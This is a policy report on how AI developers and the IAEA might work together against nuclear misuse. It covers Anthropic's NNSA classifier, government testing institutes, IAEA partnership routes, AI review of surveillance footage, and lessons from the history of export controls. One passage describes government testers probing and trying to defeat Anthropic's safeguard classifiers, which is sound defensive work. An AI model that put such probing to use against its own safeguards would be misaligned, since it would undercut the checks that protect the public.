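Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach through the FMF and called the project a "blueprint" for other developers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. These statements don't show that anyone has adopted the method, so a nuclear agency that wants to know should ask each developer whether it runs a nuclear classifier and who checked it.

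Other companies probably couldn't copy the safeguard "easily". The engineering is ordinary, and a large developer could reproduce it in weeks. But Anthropic describes other companies doing this "in partnership with NNSA", so each would need time from the agency's experts and permission to hold the list. American firms with government contracts may get both. A Chinese developer almost certainly wouldn't, and a European one might have to wait for its own government to negotiate. Each company would also have to run its own tests, because its users and model differ from Anthropic's. The method is of little use for open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor.

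In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to make its models available to about 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that some of the work concerns reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review particular uses and advise on AI safety. The laboratories use the models for their own research, whereas the NNSA's red-teaming tested what the public could do with a model. Still, OpenAI has cleared staff who already deal with weapons scientists, which would save it a lot of time if it wanted a classifier like Anthropic's.

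### Testing by the government AI institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government institutes that test frontier models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their models for national security risks before release, according to Axios.

The institutes' published work with Anthropic is mostly on subjects other than nuclear weapons. In the report on Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI appears under biological weapons and cybersecurity, and the UK AISI under alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. In the report on Claude Opus 5, the UK AISI appears under cybersecurity and alignment. Either institute may also do nuclear tests that it doesn't publicise. But the nuclear weapons experts work elsewhere in government, at the NNSA in the United States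 and, in Britain, at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds the country's warheads. An institute would need to borrow these experts or pass the model on to them.

The institutes can also offer a nuclear project their experience in attacking model safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers tried to defeat some of the company's classifiers before and after it deployed them. They found a range of weaknesses, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its defences. The NNSA's experts know which conversations are dangerous, but they aren't necessarily good at deceiving software. Both groups should therefore test a nuclear classifier, and the institutes' testers could do much of their part using harmless stand-in subjects, without access to nuclear secrets.

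A US executive order of 2026 may make such testing more regular. It sets up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, although developers can decline to take part. The Associated Press account of the order doesn't mention nuclear tests. If the government wants to include them, it will have to prepare in advance, because the NNSA took a year to get from its first tests to a list of indicators. Within a month, it could do little more than use questions and marking schemes it already had.

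## Working with the IAEA: legal channels and AI tools for inspectors

An AI company that works with the NNSA deals with one government, while the IAEA answers to about 180 and holds much of their information in confidence. The IAEA's staff can still sign agreements, buy software and take advice without asking the member States to vote each time. The agency says it is broadening its partners in verification beyond States to include private companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups.

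### Five routes for a company

| Route | Who has to agree | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Arrangement | The company, and the IAEA's Director General or a deputy | Joint work on agreed subjects, using information the IAEA is free to share |
| Collaborating Centre | The IAEA, the institution and normally its government | Several years of research, testing or training under a work plan |
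| Member State Support Programme | The government that pays, and the IAEA's safeguards department | Developing tools for inspectors, and lending experts to the IAEA |
| Procurement | The IAEA's purchasing office, usually after a competition | Selling a product or service under contract |
| Technical workshop | The IAEA department that invites the participants | Giving advice and showing what a tool can do |

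A Practical Arrangement is usually the simplest option for a company to sign in its own name. It normally creates no binding legal duties and commits neither side to spend money. It gives the company a recognised relationship with the IAEA, which is good publicity, but the two sides still have to agree separately on any work.

The IAEA designates research institutions, mostly universities and laboratories, as Collaborating Centres. An AI company would normally take part by working with a university that is already a Collaborating Centre.

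The Support Programmes matter most for tools that inspectors will use. More than twenty governments run one. The safeguards department describes something it needs, and a government that wants to help pays a laboratory or company in its own country to develop it. A small office at Brookhaven National Laboratory manages the US programme day to day. WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) mentions a newer programme, through which the United Arab Emirates contributes technical expertise and training. A company that wants to use this route must first persuade its own government, or find a foreign partner if its government has no programme.

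Governments can also lend the IAEA a "cost-free expert", a specialist whose salary the government pays. This is probably the most realistic way for an AI engineer to work with real inspection data, because the engineer joins the IAEA and takes on its duty of confidentiality. The engineer can't take the data back to their company afterwards.

A company can sell to the IAEA without a government's support, although its country's export laws still apply. The IAEA advertises tenders on the UN's purchasing website, where suppliers have to register. Even after a company wins a tender, inspectors can't rely on its tool until the safeguards department has tested it and authorised its use.

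Workshops involve the least paperwork. Governments sometimes pay for outside experts to attend, as the Support Programmes of Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did for the IAEA's AI workshop in January 2025. A company new to working with the IAEA could start with a workshop, after reading the list of needs that the safeguards department publishes for donors.

### Atomic Canyon and Purdue

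Atomic Canyon is a Californian start-up that sells AI search tools to the nuclear industry. It launched publicly in March 2024 with a product called Neutron, trained on millions of pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two months later it announced a project with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build an open-source model that handles nuclear terminology.

In December 2025, its founder, Trey Lauderdale, and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, signed a Practical Arrangement in Vienna. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the arrangement lets the company use IAEA data to refine its models and work on tools for finding international information about nuclear energy. It covers the IAEA's unclassified information, including publications, and the two sides plan to distribute the tools trained on this information.

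The word "unclassified" implies that the arrangement excludes camera footage, inspection reports and the plant designs that States submit. The confidentiality rules in the safeguards agreements would stop the IAEA from handing these over anyway. But an organisation has many unclassified internal papers that it doesn't publish, so a member State could reasonably ask for a list of the data sets the company will receive.

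The benefit is likely to be modest. A regulator in a country planning its first reactor may have to read hundreds of IAEA documents, and a good search tool would save a lot of time. But the tool could misstate a safety standard under the IAEA's name. Anyone negotiating a similar arrangement should settle who corrects such mistakes, whether competitors can have the same data, and whether the company may keep using the trained model after it ends.

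Atomic Canyon's product also raises some concern about misuse. It makes large amounts of scattered public nuclear information easy to use, which the experts in the Vienna workshops worried AI could do. Guerra, a nuclear safety engineer, and Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, warn that giving AI models sensitive nuclear data could help States or groups that lack the know-how to build weapons. Their warning is mainly about licensing documents and applies only weakly to IAEA publications, most of which anyone can download. It would apply more strongly if the company later combined these publications with documents from individual plants.

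Nuclear Engineering International also presents the partnership as a way to speed up the deployment of advanced US nuclear technology, in line with an order by President Trump. Officials from the US Departments of State and Energy attended the signing. The emphasis on US technology may only be how the American side promotes the partnership, but the IAEA serves every member State and has to be careful not to appear to help one country's exporters.

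By late 2026, the arrangement had produced no obvious public result, such as a released search tool or a test of how accurately such a tool answers questions about IAEA documents.

The Center for Science of Information at Purdue University, in Indiana, is the IAEA's first Collaborating Centre for AI in nuclear power, under a five-year agreement that covers reactor design, plant operation and training. Nuclear Engineering International reports that one of the centre's jobs is to run a "benchmarking hub", where a benchmark is a shared problem on which people can try different AI tools and compare the results. Hany Abdel-Khalik, a professor at the centre, argues that the nuclear industry won't benefit fully from AI unless somebody can measure reliably how well it works.

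Atomic Canyon builds a product, while Purdue helps others evaluate products. Neither arrangement is about inspections, but Purdue's role would be easier to adapt to them. A university could publish test problems based on a fictional nuclear plant, so that companies could show what their tools do without seeing any State's data.

### What the inspectors were advised to do

The IAEA's safeguards department held a workshop on AI in Vienna from 27 to 29 January 2025, the third in a series on emerging technologies. It invited 30 outside experts from universities, research institutes, governments and companies. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* summarises their views, which are advice to the department, not its policy.

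The department was already using AI to review surveillance footage and to find relevant items in open sources, such as news reports and scientific papers. For footage, the experts suggested trying models that handle both images and text. These could look for unexpected movements of nuclear material and let reviewers search the images by typing a description. Software might also detect when a camera is about to fail, which matters because a gap in the footage can force inspectors to measure the material again.

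They advised the IAEA to build its own benchmarks for satellite images, because a model that recognises aeroplanes and car parks in ordinary tests may do badly on a half-finished industrial building under snow. For documents, they favoured retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and writes an answer that cites them, so an analyst can check the originals. They also liked knowledge graphs, which record people, companies and places and the links between them.

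Most of the general advice was cautious. The IAEA should pick a well-defined task, use a simple model, test it on a small scale and expand only if it works. Smaller and older kinds of machine learning are easier to understand and sometimes perform better. The experts treated hallucinations, or invented answers, as a persistent problem with language models that the IAEA has to plan for.

Four requirements would affect any supplier:

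- **Data.** The tool needs good examples to learn from, and the IAEA has to bring together information that is now in separate systems. The experts suggested trying synthetic data, as long as the IAEA checks that a tool trained on it works on the real thing.
- **Explanation.** Nobody can fully explain some models' decisions, so the IAEA has to test their outputs rigorously and keep records.
- **Security.** The tool has to meet the IAEA's information security rules and run on its limited computing equipment. The experts warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, add risks such as unauthorised access and manipulated data.
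- **Human review.** AI can't replace inspectors and analysts, and it may not recommend safeguards conclusions.

The participants also described AI as producing patterns without reasoning. Models have improved a lot since January 2025, and some people would now dispute that description. But the rule about conclusions doesn't depend on it. When the IAEA tells its Board that it can't account for a State's material, somebody has to explain and defend the finding, and citing the software's output isn't enough.

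The IAEA may be an unattractive customer for a large AI company. The company's most profitable product is usually a very large model on its own servers, whereas the IAEA needs a small one that runs on the agency's own machines. The IAEA also has little money to spend. Its 2025 budget, reprinted in *Resolutions Adopted and Other Relevant Decisions Taken During the 68th Regular Session* (2024), included about €1.4 million in capital funding for verification, although donors pay for some equipment separately.

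Open-weight models fit these needs well. The IAEA can run one without sending anything to its developer, test it for as long as it likes and keep the same version for years. People who worry about misuse have good reason to dislike these models, but a general ban on publishing them would also deprive inspectors of some of their most practical tools.

### From a camera to an inspector's decision

Reviewing surveillance footage is a good example because the task is repetitive and the mistakes are easy to picture. Suppose a camera films a pond where a power plant stores its used fuel. The fuel contains plutonium, so the IAEA wants to know whether anyone removes any fuel.

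The camera sits in a sealed housing and takes a picture at fixed intervals. It digitally signs each picture so that later changes can be detected. Software then searches the pictures for signs of a possible removal, such as a crane carrying a heavy transport container. A human reviewer compares the flagged pictures with the movements the plant has declared.

Most flagged events will match a declaration or turn out to be maintenance. If one does neither, the reviewer checks other evidence, such as seals and radiation monitors, and the IAEA may ask the State for an explanation. Inspectors can then go to the pond and count or measure the fuel. The IAEA would consider whether material is missing only after all these steps.

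The IAEA wants software for the first step because its cameras produce so much footage. If each of its roughly 1,400 cameras took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 147 million a year, though the real interval varies from place to place. At one second per picture, looking at them all would take nearly 41,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 25 people.

The workshop summary gives no error rates, so the next table uses invented ones. It assumes that a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in 30 seconds.

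| False alarms per picture | Per camera each year | All cameras each year | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,051 | 1.5 million | 12,300 hours |
| 0.1% | 105 | 147,000 | 1,230 hours |
| 0.01% | 11 | 14,700 | 123 hours |

Even the worst of these rates would save more than two-thirds of the work. But, as with any classifier, fewer false alarms usually mean more missed removals. The IAEA can choose a sensible setting by comparing what the two mistakes cost. If p is the chance that a picture shows a real removal, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss, flagging the picture is worthwhile when

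p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose missing a removal leads to 500 hours of extra inspection work later, while a false alarm takes 30 seconds to review. The software should then flag any picture with more than about a 1 in 60,000 chance of showing a removal. If asking the State to explain a picture takes 40 hours of work, the IAEA should do so only when the chance is above about 7 per cent. The software should therefore flag pictures on much weaker evidence than a reviewer needs before asking the State for an explanation.

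The 500-hour figure is a simplification that favors the software, because the real harm from a miss is lost time. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of a weapon's worth of used fuel within about three months, though it allows longer in some States that have the broader conclusion. If the cameras miss a removal, inspectors may still find it at the next full count of the fuel, but that could be up to a year away, giving the State time to do a lot with the material.

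A false alarm can also do more than waste staff time if the reviewer passes it on. The plant may have to interrupt its work so that inspectors can count the fuel, and the State may feel accused. If other governments learn of the alarm during a political crisis, they may treat an unanswered question as proof of cheating.

Software can miss a removal that appears in many pictures because its mistakes are not independent. A broken lamp or a badly parked crane can spoil every picture taken in an hour. A company that overlooks this may claim that its software hardly ever misses a removal. For example, if a removal takes an hour and appears in 12 pictures, software that recognises it in 80 per cent of pictures would have about a 4 in a billion chance of missing all 12, but only if its mistakes were independent.

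Human reviewers can catch the software's false alarms but very few of its misses, because they see only the pictures it has flagged. To find misses, the IAEA can also give reviewers a random sample of unflagged pictures and secretly add test pictures that show a staged removal. If the software finds all of 60 varied test removals, its true miss rate for removals of that kind is probably below 5 per cent. The IAEA would have to repeat the test after every software update and at each type of plant.

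The company can't look at the footage to train its software, and hardly any real footage of a diversion exists. It could train the software on staged or computer-generated scenes and let IAEA staff run it on the real footage. The staff would then tell the company what kinds of mistakes the software made, without saying where. Anthropic and the NNSA handled a similar problem in much the same way when they built their classifier.

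### Forged documents and images

The IAEA also has to consider that someone may use AI to deceive it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* notes that the Agency uses AI to analyse satellite images and scientific publications when it checks whether a State has declared everything. The paper lists AI-generated false information and manipulated satellite images among the risks.

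Forgery is an old problem for inspectors. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA's head told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. His staff had found crude errors, including a letter supposedly signed by a minister who had left office years earlier. A forger with a good language model would be less likely to make such mistakes.

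Some of the IAEA's evidence is much easier to fake than the rest. A forger would have to break into a sealed camera and defeat its digital signature to fake its footage, and would need physical material to fake a uranium sample. Satellite images are reasonably safe if the IAEA buys them directly from the operator and compares several suppliers. Scanned letters and images from websites or unnamed informants are much weaker evidence.

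Repetition can make a forgery more convincing. If one false report leads to twenty news articles, software that counts sources may treat the report as strongly confirmed. An analyst using a knowledge graph needs to see where each claim first appeared and count those twenty articles as one source.

Besides the risk that analysts believe a fake, a State could dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated, or somebody could send so many plausible documents that analysts waste months on them. The experts at the 2025 workshop suggested specially trained detection models, fact-checking tools and staff training. Detection models are probably the least dependable of these in the long run, because forgers can test their fakes against them. Evidence from a physical visit or an environmental sample is harder to dispute, but the IAEA needs the legal right to collect it.

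AI companies could help the IAEA identify AI-generated images without seeing any inspection data. A company that puts hidden marks in the images its models generate could give the agency a quick way to check for those marks. Finding one would show that an image is artificial, but not finding one would prove very little, since forgers can use another developer's model.

### "Atoms for Algorithms"

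The IAEA's most prominent event on AI, its first International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Energy in December 2025, was mainly about supplying data centres with electricity and using AI in nuclear plants, rather than tools for inspectors. Atomic Canyon signed its arrangement there.

The meeting largely brought together the nuclear industry and its regulators to discuss AI. Representatives of 252 organisations registered, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only 13 were AI and technology companies, though they included Google and Oracle. There were also 29 regulators, 28 universities, 25 nuclear suppliers and 23 plant operators, but only eight non-governmental organisations.

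In his opening speech, Grossi called the relationship between the two industries a "structural alliance" and named it "Atoms for Algorithms". He argued that nuclear power suits data centres because it is low-carbon and runs day and night. He also recommended small modular reactors, which a company can add one at a time as its data centre grows. He mentioned inspections last among four examples of how AI improves nuclear work, and said AI still needs a human to make sure it is right and impartial.

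If the alliance succeeds, inspectors will have more work. Grossi said that more than 30 countries without nuclear power want to introduce it. New reactors in most of those countries would come under IAEA safeguards, and the inspectors' budget may not grow to match. He later told NDTV that nobody can expect the IAEA to hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor starts up, and that technology has to fill the gap. It would be reasonable to ask the companies that will benefit from the new reactors to help pay for that technology, preferably through governments, so that the IAEA doesn't depend on firms with an interest in its findings.

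### Whether the commercial partnership crowds out misuse

Someone worried about proliferation could object that the IAEA has its best access to AI companies when it discusses electricity, and doesn't use that access to discuss misuse. This objection has some support, since the arrangements with Atomic Canyon and Purdue are both about nuclear energy, and the speech that named the alliance was mostly about power supply.

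The emphasis was similar at the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, in September 2026. An advertisement in CNews, paid for by the Russian nuclear industry, describes an event there on digital technology where speakers discussed using AI to design, build and run plants. It mentions rules for the safe use of AI but not proliferators who might use it.

However, the IAEA sent a nuclear security official to the separate Vienna panel on misuse the day before the symposium. The January 2025 workshop considered how AI might help produce nuclear material and concluded that preventing misuse requires policymakers and industry to work together. The IAEA also planned a research project on securing the AI in small reactors. Fuming Jiang, who directs its office for coordinating safety and security, told NDTV that the agency helps States prevent the hacking of nuclear plants.

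The regular budget also gives no sign that work on electricity has taken money from inspections. For 2025, member states gave nuclear verification about €171 million of the €439 million operating budget. Nuclear power, the fuel cycle and nuclear science together received about €48 million, and safety and security about €43 million. Member states approved these sums more than a year before the symposium, so the budget can't reflect its effects. Still, given this split, it is hard to argue that the IAEA as a whole is mainly a promoter of nuclear power.

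The objection is most convincing when it concerns the attention of senior people. A company's energy buyers now have a reason to meet Grossi, but the people who test its models still don't. The IAEA could remedy this with little effort by asking each AI company that attends an energy event to name a security contact, then introducing that person to the IAEA's nuclear security staff.

The symposium's best-known critics worry instead about using AI to run reactors. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a presentation by Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy, who imagined AI helping to design, license and run reactors. He estimated on one slide that people would intervene less than 5 per cent of the time during normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf saw this as a deliberate move away from human control. Sofia Guerra, who was in the audience, feared that small AI mistakes could build up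 into a serious accident, or that operators would lose the skills to respond to one.

These are mostly fears about accidents. Bahran, who was speaking for the US government and not the IAEA, also said that humans would stay "in the loop", at least in design. The nuclear industry is also far from a consensus on his plan. In the CNews advertisement, Mikhail Obolensky of a Rosatom company said that AI can't yet be used to justify the safety of engineering decisions, and claimed that IAEA experts agreed. Rosatom competes with American reactor builders, so his opinion isn't neutral.

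Grossi replied in 2026 that the IAEA uses AI with "human-in-the-loop guarantees" and will do nothing "without the critical eye of our experts". The promise is clear, but it covers only the IAEA's own checks. It doesn't address Khlaaf and Guerra's concerns about reactors, or concerns about what a chatbot might tell a thief. Even for inspections it needs more detail, because experts can't review images that the software never shows them. The IAEA could strengthen the promise by saying how often its staff check footage that the software didn't flag.

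### What the member States have authorised

The IAEA has a mandate to work on AI for inspections. Its safeguards agreements require it to "take full account of technological developments", and the safeguards department relies on this wording for its AI projects. It can therefore try out better software for reviewing footage without a new decision by its member States.

Beyond that, the member States have given very little direction. In their 2024 resolution on nuclear safety, they recognised the possible benefits and challenges of new technologies, "inter alia artificial intelligence", and the need for countries to cooperate on them. This passage is in the preamble, which gives background and does not instruct the staff. It also covers only safety, not inspections or misuse.

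In September 2026 the General Conference did not agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, including the one on safeguards, according to the Russian mission in Vienna (RIA Novosti, 2026). These resolutions set priorities for the IAEA's staff, so the conference missed its usual chance to say what it wants done about AI. It did adopt some other texts, including one that calls for IAEA safeguards at all nuclear facilities in the Middle East (Xinhua, *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East*, 2026).

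Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said the core resolutions had broken down for the second year in a row and warned of a crisis, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Ulyanov sees alarming trends of crisis nature within IAEA*. The first year, 2025, was less bad than that suggests, since the IAEA's list of that year's resolutions includes ones on nuclear safety, nuclear security and nuclear science. None of the listed titles is about strengthening safeguards, though one resolution is untitled. Ulyanov also isn't a detached observer, because Russia is a party to some of the disputes that divide the conference, such as the one over Ukraine.

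Members of the NPT Review Conference in May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, so anything delegates said there about AI remains the view of their own governments.

None of this stops the IAEA from signing a Practical Arrangement or buying a tool, but it does leave staff more exposed if a project becomes controversial. A new programme on the misuse of AI models would be especially vulnerable, because a government that disliked it could say the members had never asked for it. For now, such a project would be easier to defend as technical advice on nuclear security, given to States that request it and paid for by donors.

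The IAEA's safeguards symposium in November 2026 was more practical for companies. About 1,000 people from more than 100 countries attended. Before it opened, Madden announced an evening on how the nuclear industry works with inspectors and a day of training on applying IAEA safeguards to new reactors. At the opening, the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, pointed to closer work with companies and regulators on designing technology with inspections in mind.

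Xinhua's report on the symposium's opening mentions innovation and better inspection equipment, but no new policy or project on AI. WAM reported that the Emirati regulator described how it had moved its accounting of nuclear material to digital systems. That step probably has to come before any new AI model, since software can't compare a camera's pictures with a plant's declarations if the declarations are on paper. The IAEA holds this symposium only every four years, so a company with a useful tool would do better to contact its government's Support Programme than to wait for the next one.

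## Reporting suspicious customers: what nuclear suppliers learned

An AI company's reviewers may one day read a series of flagged conversations and conclude that the user is probably buying equipment for a secret nuclear programme. If they only close the account, the buyer can open another one elsewhere, and no government or inspector will learn what the company saw. Manufacturers of industrial equipment have had customers like this since the 1970s. *Next steps to stop an illicit trade* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2018) points out that all recent nuclear weapons programmes have relied heavily on illicit purchases of technology. AI companies therefore have good reason to study the manufacturers' experience.

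### How the Khan network bought from ordinary firms

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, learned about uranium enrichment at Almelo in the Netherlands. PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, describes how he used that knowledge and his contacts among European suppliers to obtain exports for Pakistan's nuclear programme. He began in the 1970s, when export controls were loose, and posed as a businessman dealing in dual-use goods, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

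*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did deals with Khan. Some ran legitimate and illicit businesses side by side. Much of this kind of trade broke no law, because it exploited gaps in national export rules. One British businessman who supplied Khan for 25 years boasted that his shipments always complied with the controls in force at the time. A firm that checked only whether a sale was legal could therefore supply a weapons programme for decades.

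Khan later became a seller, and his network supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. By the time of the Libyan deal, it was largely a private criminal business. The network also put designs on computer disks, so proliferators were trading in knowledge as well as machines long before AI models existed. Fitzpatrick believes that putting the designs on disks helped to lower the technical barriers to nuclear weapons significantly.

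Libya's weapons programme became public in December 2003, which also exposed Khan's smuggling network. Khan was arrested in 2004, after more than 30 years of smuggling, according to *Nuclear Black Markets* (Albright 2007). Bunn and colleagues credit international police and intelligence work with breaking up the network. They say it ran for so long because few companies had strong controls and governments failed to act on uncertain information. When a company reports a vague suspicion, a government has to be willing to investigate it.

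### The IAEA asks about refused enquiries

Before the Libyan disclosure, the IAEA had detected weak signs of a secret programme there but couldn't tell whether they mattered. Tarvainen (2009), in *Unfair Trade*, explains that the agency's inspections dealt with facilities and individual States, whereas the network operated across borders. Some governments didn't know what traders were doing in their free-trade zones. In November 2004 the agency set up a unit in its safeguards department to analyse nuclear trade. Tarvainen headed the unit when he wrote the article.

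In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments and companies for information, reasoning that a secret nuclear programme has to buy some sensitive goods on the open market and leaves traces when it does. If a manufacturer turns down a suspicious enquiry, there is no sale or customs record. An email in the manufacturer's files may be the only trace, and unless somebody passes it on, the buyer can try the next manufacturer.

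The IAEA approached governments first. By the end of 2007 it had invited about 20 States to contribute, and several were already telling it about export licences they had refused and enquiries their companies hadn't fulfilled. Taking part was voluntary, and the IAEA agreed to treat the information as highly confidential. Its analysts combined it with other evidence on procurement networks to judge whether States had declared all their nuclear activities.

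The IAEA's staff also proposed that the Board ask every member to provide such information, still voluntarily. The committee that considered the idea couldn't agree on any recommendation.

Companies gained little directly from reporting suspicious customers. A firm that checks its enquiries carefully is less likely to be blacklisted, lose its export privileges or pay a fine, which Tarvainen says could reach $100 million. But it gets most of that protection by refusing suspicious orders, whether or not it reports them.

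Reporting carries its own risks for suppliers. According to the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*, some firms are likely to hold back because they fear prosecution, even over enquiries they turned down, and because the details are commercially sensitive. The article proposes that a neutral third party collect the reports and remove anything that identifies the firm. It draws on Project Alpha, a scheme sponsored by the British government and based at a London university, which collected suspicious enquiries itself. The project began in 2011 and worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies in two years.

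For reasons of confidentiality, the IAEA also didn't tell governments in return which buyers it distrusted, although this would have helped them decide on export licences. According to Fitzpatrick, this made some governments reluctant to let it deal with their companies. Bunn and colleagues found in 2018 that most States still didn't allow the IAEA to talk to firms directly, and NTI (2023) reports that some member States also resist broader links between the agency and industry in nuclear security.

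It is hard to say how much the programme achieved. Tarvainen doesn't report how many enquiries the IAEA received or whether any of them led it to a secret nuclear programme. Fitzpatrick called the outreach promising in 2007 but wanted to see results before expanding it. In 2018, Bunn and colleagues still found little reporting from businesses to governments. Albright, Brannan and Stricker point out in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that nobody knows how many procurement operations exist. Even a full count of the reports therefore wouldn't show how effective the programme was.

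The IAEA still analyses trade. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows one of its analysts, and the UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* lists help with trade data between 2016 and 2021. But much of this work can rely on public sources and official statistics, so it doesn't show that companies still report the enquiries they refuse.

### What Leybold changed

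Leybold, a German maker of industrial equipment, went further than the law required. In the 1970s and 1980s, its products reached nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa. *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) cites an Iraqi trip report as evidence that some Leybold officials knew what one proposed sale was for. Leybold denied knowingly supplying a weapons programme, Iraq didn't buy that item, and investigations in the United States and Germany led to no successful prosecutions. But the company lost business in Japan and the United States because of the bad publicity.

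New managers took over Leybold in October 1990 and dismissed some staff, including one very senior official. They opened a central export control office in May 1991, and in March 1992 the board announced a charter that put nonproliferation ahead of sales. Under the charter, the company would refuse even a legal order if it had reason to believe the goods would go to a nuclear weapons programme. The control office had to sign off on every shipment before it left.

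By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases, or roughly 150 a month. Staff had to find out who the customer was and what the equipment was for. They also kept a database, which showed when a refused request came back under another name. After the office turned down an Indian order, the same request arrived from a trading company in Bangkok and later from a firm in Moscow.

The policy cost tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost business, according to *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993). Leybold refused to sell spare parts to an Israeli nuclear research centre, although German law allowed the sale. It also refused to start up a machine it had already sold to India's atomic energy department for civilian use, and paid a substantial penalty.

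Most of this account comes from Leybold's own managers, who had an interest in repairing its reputation. The account shows that a company can change its practices quickly after a scandal, but it doesn't show how many of the refused orders were for weapons. Some, like the Indian one, may have been for peaceful work. An AI company that copied the policy too closely would refuse service to many engineers because of where they live.

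A later case shows more clearly why a central office is useful. In October 2006 a suspected Pakistani purchasing agent sent the same enquiry to several European sales agents of one large manufacturer. The purchasing agent also made a second enquiry, which a company in Dubai repeated. A single sales agent would have seen only an ordinary request. Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009), in *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement*, describe how the manufacturer's export control office put the enquiries together, told the sales agents not to supply the goods and notified the authorities.

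The manufacturer estimated that fewer than one in 1,000 enquiries were illicit. Many of the goods weren't on any control list, so the office looked at who was asking and how often. An AI company can similarly review an account's conversations together, but if it deletes records after a month, it won't notice a pattern that takes three months to appear.

### What the law required and what it left to companies

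Export-control law didn't stop much of this trade. The US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. JTA's *Germany Admits Contributing to Iraq's Chemical, Nuclear Arsenal* reports a similar admission by the German economics minister, after German officials had insisted that any such shipments were illegal. Germany then tightened its export rules and criminal law and put more staff on enforcement.

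UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted after the Khan network came to light, requires export controls but lets each government decide what to require of its companies. A government that runs its own illicit purchasing is unlikely to enforce controls against itself. *Outlawing State Sponsored Nuclear Procurement Programs* (2016), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argues that such purchasing undermines a key objective of the resolution.

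In 2012 Germany began a series of conferences, known as the Wiesbaden Process, where companies and governments discuss how to carry out UN Security Council Resolution 1540. *Lessons Learned from Industry Engagement in Export Controls* (Dorawa and Wallace, 2023) mentions that researchers from a US national laboratory attended one of the meetings with many kinds of industry representatives. These conferences help officials learn what companies find difficult, but a company with an urgent suspicion needs someone it can contact the same day.

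The main exporters of nuclear power plants adopted their own Principles of Conduct in 2011, with help from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The principles are voluntary and cover nonproliferation along with subjects such as safety, waste and business ethics. The exporters sell whole plants, mostly to utilities and governments, so their principles are of little use to a small manufacturer that receives a suspicious inquiry by email.

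| Action | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|
| Getting a licence to export controlled goods | Yes |
| Naming an executive personally answerable for exports | Yes, in Germany after the Gulf War |
| Telling the authorities that an unlisted product is meant for a nuclear weapon | Yes, for an EU exporter that knows this and still plans to export it |
| Refusing an order that the government would allow | No |
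| Sharing refused enquiries with the IAEA | No, for both the State and the company |
| Attending Wiesbaden conferences or adopting the Principles of Conduct | No |

Companies still had reasons to do more than the law required. Dorawa and Wallace interviewed six specialists who had trained foreign officials and firms in export control. The specialists recommended explaining both the rewards for good conduct and the penalties for bad conduct. Some governments give companies that attend training faster access to licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department publishes an annual report on violators called "Don't Let This Happen to You!" The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, asks governments in *Good Practice in Nuclear Exports* to give trusted status to firms with strong internal controls.

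An AI company that reports a suspicious user gets no comparable reward. A government could offer one cheaply, for example by giving companies that report responsibly a named official who answers their questions about nuclear risks.

### Planning for inspection before building

Reactor vendors have learned to consult specialists before problems arise. Under an approach called safeguards by design, they plan for IAEA inspection while they are still designing the reactor. A designer might leave room for a camera and its wiring, or make sure inspectors can reach the fuel to count it.

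American vendors do this voluntarily, since the legal obligation to accept IAEA safeguards falls on the reactor's buyer. The vendors' motive is largely commercial. Picot's *Industry engagement* quotes Jo Anna Bredenkamp of Westinghouse as saying that vendors have to address customers' concerns about IAEA safeguards from the start of the bidding. Some very small reactors have hardly any space for extra wiring or sensors once built. The IAEA holds regular workshops where vendors and regulators can discuss such problems with its staff.

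An AI company could prepare in a similar way before it releases a model. Nuclear specialists could tell it which combinations of requests are worrying. Its lawyers could decide who may read a flagged conversation, how long the company keeps it and which authority to call. Settling these questions after a case has come up would take weeks. Most of these arrangements would be part of the company's monitoring system, so they would carry over from one model to the next and wouldn't delay each release.

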